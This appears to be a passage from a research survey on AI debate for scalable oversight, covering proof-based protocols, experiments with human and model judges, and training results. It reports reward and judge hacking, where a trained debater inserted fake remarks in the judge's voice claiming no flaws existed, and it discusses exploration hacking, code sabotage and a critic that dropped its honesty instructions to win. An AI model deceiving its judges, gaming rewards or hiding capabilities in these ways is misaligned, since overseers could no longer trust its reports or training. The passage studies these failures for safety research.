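Li and colleagues keep the stability requirement but drop Bob's estimates. In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption.

If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 do not. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding one that doesn't support the assumption. If Alice had said that 50 papers support it, being wrong about a single paper would be enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding that paper could be as low as 2%. The protocol lets Bob object to such a narrow majority, and Alice then loses immediately.

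The measure of how narrow is too narrow works for any rule that combines sub-claims, not only for votes. Call a set of Alice's answers a sensitive block if flipping all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, and solves a linear program:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1

The smallest possible total weight is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, ρ. For the 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 per paper is enough, and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.88. For a two-thirds majority of a very large number of papers, ρ is 4. For a claim that is true only if all n of its sub-claims are true (a logical AND), each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1 and ρ is n.

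The usual definition is the dual of this program and gives weights to the sensitive blocks instead of the sub-claims. It maximises the total weight of those blocks, provided that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a combined weight of at most 1. The two programs always have the same optimum. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit the measure to two independent papers from that year. An older measure, block sensitivity, is the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. The 66 papers contain three separate groups of 17, with 15 papers left over, so their block sensitivity is 3. The fractional measure also uses the leftover papers, which makes it 3.88.

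The block weights also explain the link to stability. If we multiply each weight by a small number ε and treat the result as the probability that all the answers in that block are wrong together, each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, but the conclusion is wrong with probability ρε. For a two-thirds majority, a 1% chance of error in each sub-claim can become a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. If 100 sub-claims must all be true, a 1% chance of error in each can become a 100% chance of error in the conclusion, because exactly one of them could be false every time.

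On this reading, the arguments Barnes was worried about losing are still allowed, but they take a lot of work to check. An occasional essential step adds fairly little work, though. Suppose the claim about the 99 papers also depends on one dataset being genuine. The dataset needs a weight of 1, which raises ρ from 3.88 to 4.88. Bob then checks the dataset about 20% of the time and each of the 66 papers about 1.2% of the time.

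### The protocol and its two theorems

The rules set a maximum for ρ and a number of levels, d. After Alice has answered the question, each level has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers, combined by a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, must give the answer she is defending, or she loses.
2. Bob solves the linear program. If ρ is above the maximum, Alice loses.
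3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights tᵢ. It becomes the next claim.

After d levels, the judge checks the one remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it matches the judge's.

According to one theorem, an honest Alice always wins if she can find an argument for the truth that stays within the maximum ρ at every level and can answer all the sub-claims she meets. The proof works down the levels. At each level, her answers are correct, so they combine to the answer she is defending and Bob has no grounds to object. At the end, the judge agrees with her. With three levels of 99 sub-claims, she has to answer at most 297 of them, although the full tree has 970,299 claims at its lowest level.

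The other theorem says that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever she does. At least one of her answers to the sub-claims must be false, because correct answers would have combined to the correct conclusion. Flipping all her false answers would change the conclusion from wrong to right, so they form a sensitive block. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice then has to defend it at the next level. If this happens at all d levels, she reaches the judge with a false answer and loses.

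In this proof, Bob has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but he never finds out which sub-claims are false and doesn't need to. The 2018 theorem about PSPACE requires him to identify the flaw himself. Solving the linear program may still be hard for complicated rules, since q sub-claims can form up to 2^q − 1 blocks, but for a simple vote it takes one division.

### Repeating the debate to catch a lie

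With ρ = 4 and three levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64, in each run. A single win is weak evidence that Alice is honest, because a liar may win 63 times out of 64. But an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that she lied. The chance that a liar survives N independent runs is at most (63/64)ᴺ, which first falls below 1% at N = 293.

| Alice's argument at each of three levels | ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for a 99% chance |
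|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |
| All 99 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |

The full tree for 99 sub-claims per level has 970,299 claims at the bottom, so checking everything would take less work for the last kind of argument. Adding levels also requires more runs. With ρ = 4 and six levels, 99% certainty takes about 18,900 runs.

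Alice can't get around the bound by changing her argument from run to run, because it holds for every strategy, provided Bob makes fresh random choices. Taking a majority verdict over the runs helps when each debate favours the truth, but here it would let almost every liar win.

This rule, which disqualifies Alice after one loss, relies on a judge who never makes mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice has about a 95% chance of losing at least one of 293 runs. The developers could count losses instead. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false claims, an honest Alice loses 1% of runs and a liar at least 2.5%, and it takes roughly 1,500 runs to tell the two apart with 99% confidence. Counting losses also fails if the judge consistently accepts a certain false claim, because Alice can base her argument on it.

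### Why honesty is dominant in a single run

When Alice has a suitable argument for the truth, she is certain to win by being honest, whatever Bob does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy even in one run, but its advantage can be small. If Bob follows the protocol, lying may lower Alice's chance of winning by as little as 1.6 percentage points, and if he instead keeps picking true sub-claims, lying doesn't lower it at all.

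A small advantage for honesty gives a weak training signal. If developers reward Alice after each run, a liar may lose only one reward in 64. If they reward her only for surviving all of 293 runs, a liar earns the reward at most 1% of the time, but each reward requires 293 human judgments instead of one.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as dominant for both debaters, but this is less exact for Bob. If he notices that Alice always hides the false answer in the seventh paper, he does better by picking that paper than by following the protocol. In a single run, the protocol guarantees him at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of catching any lie. After enough runs, he is almost certain to catch a liar, and no other strategy can do much better.

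The prover-estimator guarantee requires more of Bob because his estimates have to fool the particular Alice he is debating. Whenever she learns to recognise a new pattern, he may need new estimates. In Li and colleagues' protocol, he can calculate his sampling probabilities from the argument in front of him, without knowing anything about her strategy.

The two guarantees also differ in which questions they cover. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 questions, 300 of which ask whether a piece of software contains a back door. With ε = 0.01, a prover-estimator equilibrium allows almost 400 wrong answers, which could include all 300 about back doors. Li and colleagues' guarantee is worst-case, so it applies to each question separately. On any of the 300, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ per run, and with near certainty after enough runs.

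But a true answer doesn't always have an acceptable argument. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and the rules allow a ρ of at most 4. If Alice honestly reports 50, Bob objects and she loses. If she falsely reports 33, her argument has a ρ of 3.88 and passes. Of the 66 papers she lists as unsupportive, 17 are false entries, so with one level Bob catches her 26% of the time and she wins the other 74%. Repeating the protocol removes nearly all of this reward for lying, but an honest answer still loses, so Alice would need some way to say that the evidence is too close to call.

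### Can another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can work with far fewer human judgments. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole tree of claims, can question Alice freely, and may consult a limited number of human judgments. If ρ is at least 4 at every split and there are three levels, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgments. Repeating the debate takes 293 to reach the same accuracy. In general, a checker with error rate e needs at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ judgments when there are d levels.

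The proof uses the block weights to choose a random set of judgments at the bottom of the tree. Reversing all of them would change the correct answer, but any single judgment is in the set with probability at most 1/ρᵈ. A checker that consults m judgments will find at most m/ρᵈ of them in the set on average. For at least one set, the expected number it finds must be no higher than this average. Reversing the judgments in that set changes the correct answer, but the checker can detect the change only if it consults one of them.

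The bound counts Bob's predictions of human judgments as well as the judge's decisions, so it also applies to doubly-efficient debate, where the judge decides only one step but Bob has to predict all of them. It assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that human judgment is a black box, which the checker can consult but not look inside.

Bob has so little to do in this protocol that a simple program could often replace him, leaving the judge with only one AI system to question. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with one prover and no opponent, for the same kind of task that doubly-efficient debate covers. According to Li and colleagues, one of its methods works when the result of a computation would stay the same even if a small share of its questions were answered wrongly. If up to 10% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result,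 ρ is at most about 10, and the judge can simply check questions at random. Li and colleagues' linear program is more flexible because it can concentrate on the questions that matter most. Their debaters can also build the argument as they go, while the single-prover method needs the whole computation fixed in advance.

Its other method avoids the lower bound by assuming that the answers to the questions follow a simple algebraic formula, which a checker can use to test answers against each other. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this kind of technique could work for human judgment, because someone would essentially have to "read the code" that produces it. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption about human judgment, or for a way to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

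## Do judges pick the true side when today's models debate?

The guarantees for the protocols in the last section apply to debaters that play optimally. Most experiments instead use ordinary language models prompted to win, which are easier to obtain. Their debates show how judges react to true and false arguments of the quality that current models can write, but not what optimal play would produce.

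### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). In their study, human judges answered questions about a long story that only the human debaters could read. The judges were more accurate with two opposed debaters than with one consultant. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

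In 2024, Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and again found that debate helped both human judges and weaker models acting as judges. Kenton and colleagues then tried mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these questions, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

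These experiments resemble the games in which speakers can prove part of what they say, because the honest debater can quote from a story the judge can't see. The advantage Khan and colleagues found for debate shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from giving the judge evidence, which is useful but doesn't show that lies are hard to defend once everyone has the same evidence.

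Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat. In these studies the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right 50% of the time.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer baseline. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, and a critic chooses whether to agree or disagree with it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, then decides whether the solution is correct. Under consultancy, the same proposer defends the same solution without a critic, so neither model has to argue for an answer it would reject.

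In an earlier study, two of the three researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, let both debaters choose their own positions, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, the judge tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate strengthened this tendency.

The new experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions, so a judge who approves everything scores badly.

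| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
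| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns come from a review of the cases that the judge got right. The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, the critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution and hardly changed how often it rejected a right one. For training, approving fewer wrong solutions is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work.

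One problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes, n, whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the supplied examples, found nothing wrong and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, tried three nodes with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

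The critic added nothing in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues say a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check. Neither condition held in either pairing, so the experiment can't show which matters more. With only five pairings, it also can't separate the effect of either condition from that of the models' general ability.

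A judge can reject a correct criticism. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a case in which the critic noticed that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks, wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and confidently dismissed the objection.

This is favourable but indirect evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The proposers had made mistakes and weren't trying to hide them. The game also wasn't zero-sum, because critics were free to agree with the proposer, and a critic that agreed won or lost together with it. The experiment supports the claim that a strong model can often get a weaker one to recognise a flaw, if the strong model can find the flaw and the weaker one checks the part it points to.

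### Two models that disagree by themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used another way to avoid assigning sides. They gave two strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept the 620 cases in which exactly one model was right. The models then debated for up to five turns, each defending its own answer.

The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker than the debaters. The comparison condition was double consultancy, in which the judge read five turns of argument from each model but neither model saw the other's arguments. Jiang and colleagues propose a protocol called disagreement resolution, in which the models look for the crux of their dispute and may switch to the other's answer. Like ColMAD, it is a collaborative method. The accuracies in the table are averages of the published figures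 over both judges and two pairs of debaters.

| Questions | Judge alone | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Always trusting the stronger debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| Average | 20% | 57% | 49% | 62% | 65% |

Most of debate's apparently large improvement over the judge alone comes from narrowing the options to two answers, one of which was always right. A judge who ignored the arguments and picked one at random would score 50%, and judges scored 49.2% with debate. On the hardest questions the judges usually failed to choose the true side, and they did better when the two models couldn't answer each other.

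This is the clearest result against the claim, at least for weak judges. The debater with the right answer had five turns to show what was wrong with the other answer, and on average gained nothing from them. The judge's ability made a difference. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini picked the true side in 64% of debates with one pair of debaters and 69% with the other, while Gemma did so in 50% and 47%.

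Disagreement resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 conditions, but the judge had very little to decide. The models reached agreement in about 98% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607, so its accuracy was essentially that of the agreed answers. A judge who knew which model was generally stronger and always took its answer would have done slightly better.

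Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are not dishonest, and say that both protocols are vulnerable to dishonest ones. Under disagreement resolution, two models with a shared interest in a false answer could agree on it, whereas debate at least rewards one of them for objecting. In a further test with one pair of debaters, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges and lost to it by about 3 points with stronger ones.

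### People gain more than model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues studied judges who start out with a view of their own. For the October 2026 study, they wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market, and the false one was that the policy only funded exploratory research.

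Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
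| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People who heard from a single consultant instead went from 51.3% to 48.8%, so hearing both sides seems to have mattered. But the improvement with debate, from 38 to 53 correct out of 92 people, is less secure than it looks. The group happened to start well below 50%, and coin tosses would produce 53 or more correct answers about 9% of the time. A second group, who later discussed the question with other judges, went from 52.0% to 63.0% by the end of the debate. That gain was in the same direction but wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

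*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with consultancy, using judges with firm views on COVID-19 and climate change. Its judges gained less from debate than those in Carro and colleagues' later experiment, but they were also more accurate to begin with.

Most of the larger models had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues therefore instructed some model judges to hold a false belief. Among these judges, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so some of these changes may reflect how each model resolved that conflict.

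Carro and colleagues had panels of three judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, deliberate after the debate. Judges who were alone in holding the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while those who were alone in holding the wrong one corrected it 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues see this as a challenge to the original claim, but it is weak evidence against debate itself, because the judges were adjusting to a majority and no debater was trying to refute anything.

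The result for people is mildly encouraging, but even a reliable average accuracy of 58% would not show that the true answer wins at equilibrium on every question. In the contract debate, the true answer wins on a question if the judge favours it more than half the time on that question. An average of 58% could come from 58% on every question, or from 90% on half the questions and 26% on the other half. In the second case, debaters who knew the judge would learn to lie on the questions with 26% accuracy.

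### Hidden sabotage and wider gaps in ability

These experiments all use short answers. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues tried debate on whole research codebases in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a research note from November 2026. Their test, Auditing Sabotage Bench, contains code from AI safety papers, some of it subtly altered to spoil the results. People find it hard to tell the altered code from the original. Debate gave little or no benefit over a single model judging alone.

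Running many agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of sabotage, raised the AUROC by about 0.09. The AUROC is the chance that a sabotaged codebase gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers, whose work is still in progress, call this improvement within noise. If the comparison with debate was equally noisy, it could have missed a benefit of similar size.

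A sabotaged codebase is like an obfuscated argument in that a small flaw is hidden in a large amount of material. A debater that suspects sabotage can't show it without finding the altered lines. The null result may have occurred because debaters didn't find those lines, but it could also have occurred because the judge failed to use a correct objection.

In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between a weaker overseer and a stronger system widens. They studied four contests between the two: debate, the deception game Mafia, a search for back doors in code, and a war game. They expressed ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. They also considered nested oversight, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one.

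According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, nested oversight succeeded more often in debate than in the other three contests at the same Elo gap, but it succeeded less often in all four as the supervised system grew stronger. The contests are very different tasks, so this decline is more informative than debate's ranking first. Any advantage the truth has in a debate does not stay constant as debaters become much stronger.

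Debate doesn't help if the gap between judge and debaters is too small either, because a critic that knows no more than the judge has nothing to add. Kenton and colleagues found that debate could lower accuracy both when the judge was far weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively explain their results for model judges the same way, with GPT-5.2 inside the useful range, Claude Sonnet 4 perhaps too close to the debaters and Gemma too far below them. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, because they were presumably the furthest from the debaters in ability and still benefited from debate.

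### Debaters that don't try hard to lie

Developers train today's models to be truthful, which may make them poor liars for reasons unrelated to debate. Jiang and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback often refuse to argue for incorrect positions. Carro and colleagues (2026) required each debater to keep a consistent general stance because they expected truthful models to drift towards the same position and differ only in wording.

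A debater can also agree to argue a side it doesn't believe, but argue it less well. In a 2025 study of moral dilemmas, Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when their assigned side matched the view they had expressed beforehand. The questions had no correct answers, so the difference can't be explained by one side being true. On factual questions, the model usually believes the true answer, so the same effect would look like an advantage for the truth.

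Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the true side wins 65 of 100 debates with assigned sides, but in 40 of those wins the dishonest debater barely tries. The true side then won only 25 of the other 60 debates, or 42%. If training taught the dishonest debater to try every time, and judges still picked the true side 42% of the time, lying would become a better strategy than honesty.

Training could also raise the truth's win rate, because prompted models are not especially good at refutation either, and a trained opponent might find flaws that today's debaters miss. So the win rate measured with today's models is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for trained debaters.

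The experiment by Jiang and colleagues largely avoids the problem, since the debater with the wrong answer had reached it on its own. The true side had no advantage in that experiment. We can't attribute the whole difference from earlier studies to sincerity, because the questions were also harder and the judges were weak. But a model defending a sincere mistake is probably a better stand-in for a determined liar than a model ordered to defend a falsehood.

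### Persuasion without accuracy

Judges may also respond to persuasive skill, whether or not the argument is true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change British participants' views on policy in text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the topics and were paid to prepare. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

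The AI system's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It averaged about 294 words per message and made around 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than elite debaters who had trained against it.

Accuracy mattered much less. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with a change of opinion. Participants could barely tell when claims were false, as the correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had made things up was only 0.05. These are all correlations, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy experimentally.

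The study gives reason to worry about judges who hear only one side, as in consultancy. It doesn't test the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because nobody was there to refute anything. In a debate, both sides can write equally fast, so neither gains an advantage from volume.

Even with a word limit, the liar may have an advantage if false claims are shorter than their refutations. Suppose each debater has 100 words, a false claim takes 20 and a refutation takes 40. The liar can make five claims, and the honest debater can refute only two. A judge who counts surviving claims will side with the liar, because three remain. But the honest debater needs to refute only one claim to win if the judge follows Irving and colleagues' suggestion and punishes any misleading statement that the opponent exposes.

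Some evidence suggests that more skilful debating can help judges find the truth when they hear both sides. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, using best-of-N to select more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate, and the most persuasive debaters improved more when defending correct answers than wrong ones. But the debaters were models trained to be truthful, arguing about a text that contained the answer.

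## Does training lead debaters to the predicted equilibrium?

The predictions about equilibrium concern debaters that have learned to win, so testing them requires training. Buhl and colleagues put this step first in their safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting. In their example, a company uses an AI agent for its own AI research, and the danger is that the agent will sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The argument needs four claims:

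1. Debate training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent answers nearly all questions correctly.
3. Further training during use stops the error rate from rising.
4. The agent can't do serious damage with so few errors.

Theorems about debate protocols support the second claim, but they don't apply to a trained model unless the first claim also holds.

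### Why training might stop somewhere else

In this safety case, an equilibrium is a pair of trained models, not a pair of moves in one debate. Neither model could win noticeably more often, averaged over all questions, if it had different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). "Global" means the comparison includes weights very different from the current ones.

Buhl and colleagues divide the first claim into three. A suitable pair of models with realistic computing needs must exist, which a proof could show. Training must converge, which developers can see when further training brings little gain. It must also converge to a global equilibrium rather than a local one, where small changes don't help but a large change would. This last claim has the weakest evidence, which is that a computer can quickly find the equilibria of Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table. Debate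 is far too big to write out this way, and language models learn by gradient descent. Training samples some debates and adjusts the weights slightly to make the responses that earned more reward more likely.

With two learners, this process can cycle instead of settling at the equilibrium. Suppose the developers make Alice defend the false answer in the contract debate, so she always misquotes clause 4 or clause 9. She wins 10% of the time if Bob quotes the clause she misquoted and 70% otherwise. In equilibrium, both choose a clause by coin toss. If Alice starts by misquoting clause 4 60% of the time, Bob learns to quote clause 4 more often, Alice moves to clause 9, and Bob follows. If both take plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.1, a full cycle takes about 53 updates, and each cycle is about 46% wider than the one before. After four cycles, the rate at which Alice misquotes clause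 4 swings between about 5% and 95%. Over whole cycles, both debaters still choose each clause about half the time on average. The results on low regret concern averages of this kind, but users get the model as it is at the end of training.

Training can also get stuck where small improvements barely raise a debater's win rate. Suppose Bob can defeat a lie only if he both finds the flaw and explains it clearly, and he manages each 1% of the time. He then wins one such debate in 10,000. Improving either skill by one percentage point adds one more win per 10,000 debates. If he already managed each half the time, the same improvement would add 50. Buhl and colleagues say they have no good evidence that training would avoid getting stuck in this way. They also suspect that models may find it hard to turn knowledge gained from experience into step-by-step arguments, which could make training impractically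 slow.

Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the most important failure. In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues admit that their focus on this failure is mostly a hunch. Among their ideas for ruling it out is to take the best of many responses from a trusted model and treat its reward as a minimum that full exploration should reach. Another is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If her reward hardly falls, they would count that as evidence that she hadn't held back.

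### Training against a weaker judge

Early training experiments used reading-comprehension questions and told the debaters which answers to defend, so training couldn't change which answers they gave. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work that didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a later attempt that did.

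A Google DeepMind team removed this restriction in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed frozen. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it.

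The team compared three protocols:

- **A:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is correct.
- **AB:** Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** Alice also replies to Bob's criticism.

One model played both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each role. Each debater could reason privately before writing. The judge voted eight times on each debate, so if Alice won six votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

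| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution (A) | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (AB) | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary judge and the correct answers. After the peak, Alice's reward under protocol A kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is judge hacking. Under AB, her accuracy stayed near its peak. The team found the peaks by checking the answers afterwards. A developer without the answers wouldn't know when to stop training, so maintaining accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference.

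The published 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak overstates the certainty of the two-point difference. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which the team acknowledges makes it overconfident. It pools three runs of protocol A and four of AB, and there was only one run with correct answers. The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Smaller and fewer updates could delay judge hacking even without debate, and a baseline with equally small updates would show how much of the delay they explain.

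### What the debaters learned to do

The transcripts are separate evidence that Bob made a difference. Under protocol A, Alice learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an opponent who wasn't there. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

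In one problem, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. Alice assumed that letter 9 would be the first typed after lunch, which gave her 2⁷ = 128 orders. She added that Bob couldn't find any flaws and that the judge would find the logic clean, and the judge accepted her answer. The correct number is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are finished.

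Alice didn't use these tricks late in training under AB, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Bob could expose some of her mistakes briefly. In one problem, she had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers and gave an answer equal to about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. Bob replied in fewer than 100 words that no three positive numbers give that value, and the judge ruled against her.

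Training made Alice's answers more accurate, but it did not make Bob honest. Some of his instructions described him as an "honest broker" whose first duty was to the truth and who should confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but the reward for winning later overrode these instructions. By then he rarely conceded, and he complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. He behaved the same way when told simply to present the strongest case against Alice.

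The same effect worked in the opposite direction when the team told Alice to hide a subtle mistake in each solution and give a wrong final answer. At first she usually obeyed, and sometimes even wrote that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction. This happened with and without Bob, but her accuracy again held up better with him.

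The result is encouraging for models instructed to give wrong answers, but it is weak evidence about exploration hacking. Alice sometimes disobeyed by accident and produced correct solutions, which training could reward. A model determined to give wrong answers might never produce any. The team calls prompted misalignment a relatively mild test and leaves learned misaligned behaviour to future work.

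### Had the debaters reached an equilibrium?

The win rate between two debaters can stay steady while both improve at the same pace, so the DeepMind team had each version of Alice debate slightly earlier and later versions of Bob, and vice versa. If later versions of Alice win more often against the same version of Bob, she is still improving. Alice improved consistently for about the first 40% of training, and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, the team saw no consistent improvement in either debater and no clear cycles of the kind in the clause example.

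This is good evidence for the second part of the safety case's claim, that training settled down, but much weaker evidence for the third. The opponents were at most 5% of the training run ahead or behind, so they had probably learned similar strategies. The test can't reveal a very different way of arguing that neither debater has tried.

Another experiment suggests that Bob could assess Alice's solutions better than he could argue about them. The team froze Alice and trained Bob with the correct answers, using two different rewards. Bob learned to classify her solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but he improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge may have been too noisy to give a clear signal, or too hard to sway. Either way, the result fits Buhl and colleagues' worry that learning to turn knowledge into a convincing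 argument can be the slow part of training.

Part of the difficulty comes from the rule for winning, which had the judge decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, so finding a flaw didn't show that the answer was wrong, and the judge might have to solve the problem again. The theoretical protocols avoid this by having the judge check only one small step.

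Learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics, which may explain why training finds tricks so easily. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while a model rewarded by the judge lost less of its reward. A plausible reason is that a method for counting typing orders helps with only a few problems, whereas a remark such as "the judge is convinced" can work on any problem, so every batch pushes the model towards the same trick.

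### When the critic takes over

The successful runs depended on a limit on the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques kept getting longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured wordy arguments. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. It was stated in the instructions, and Bob lost reward in proportion to how far he exceeded it. At 150 words, he used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

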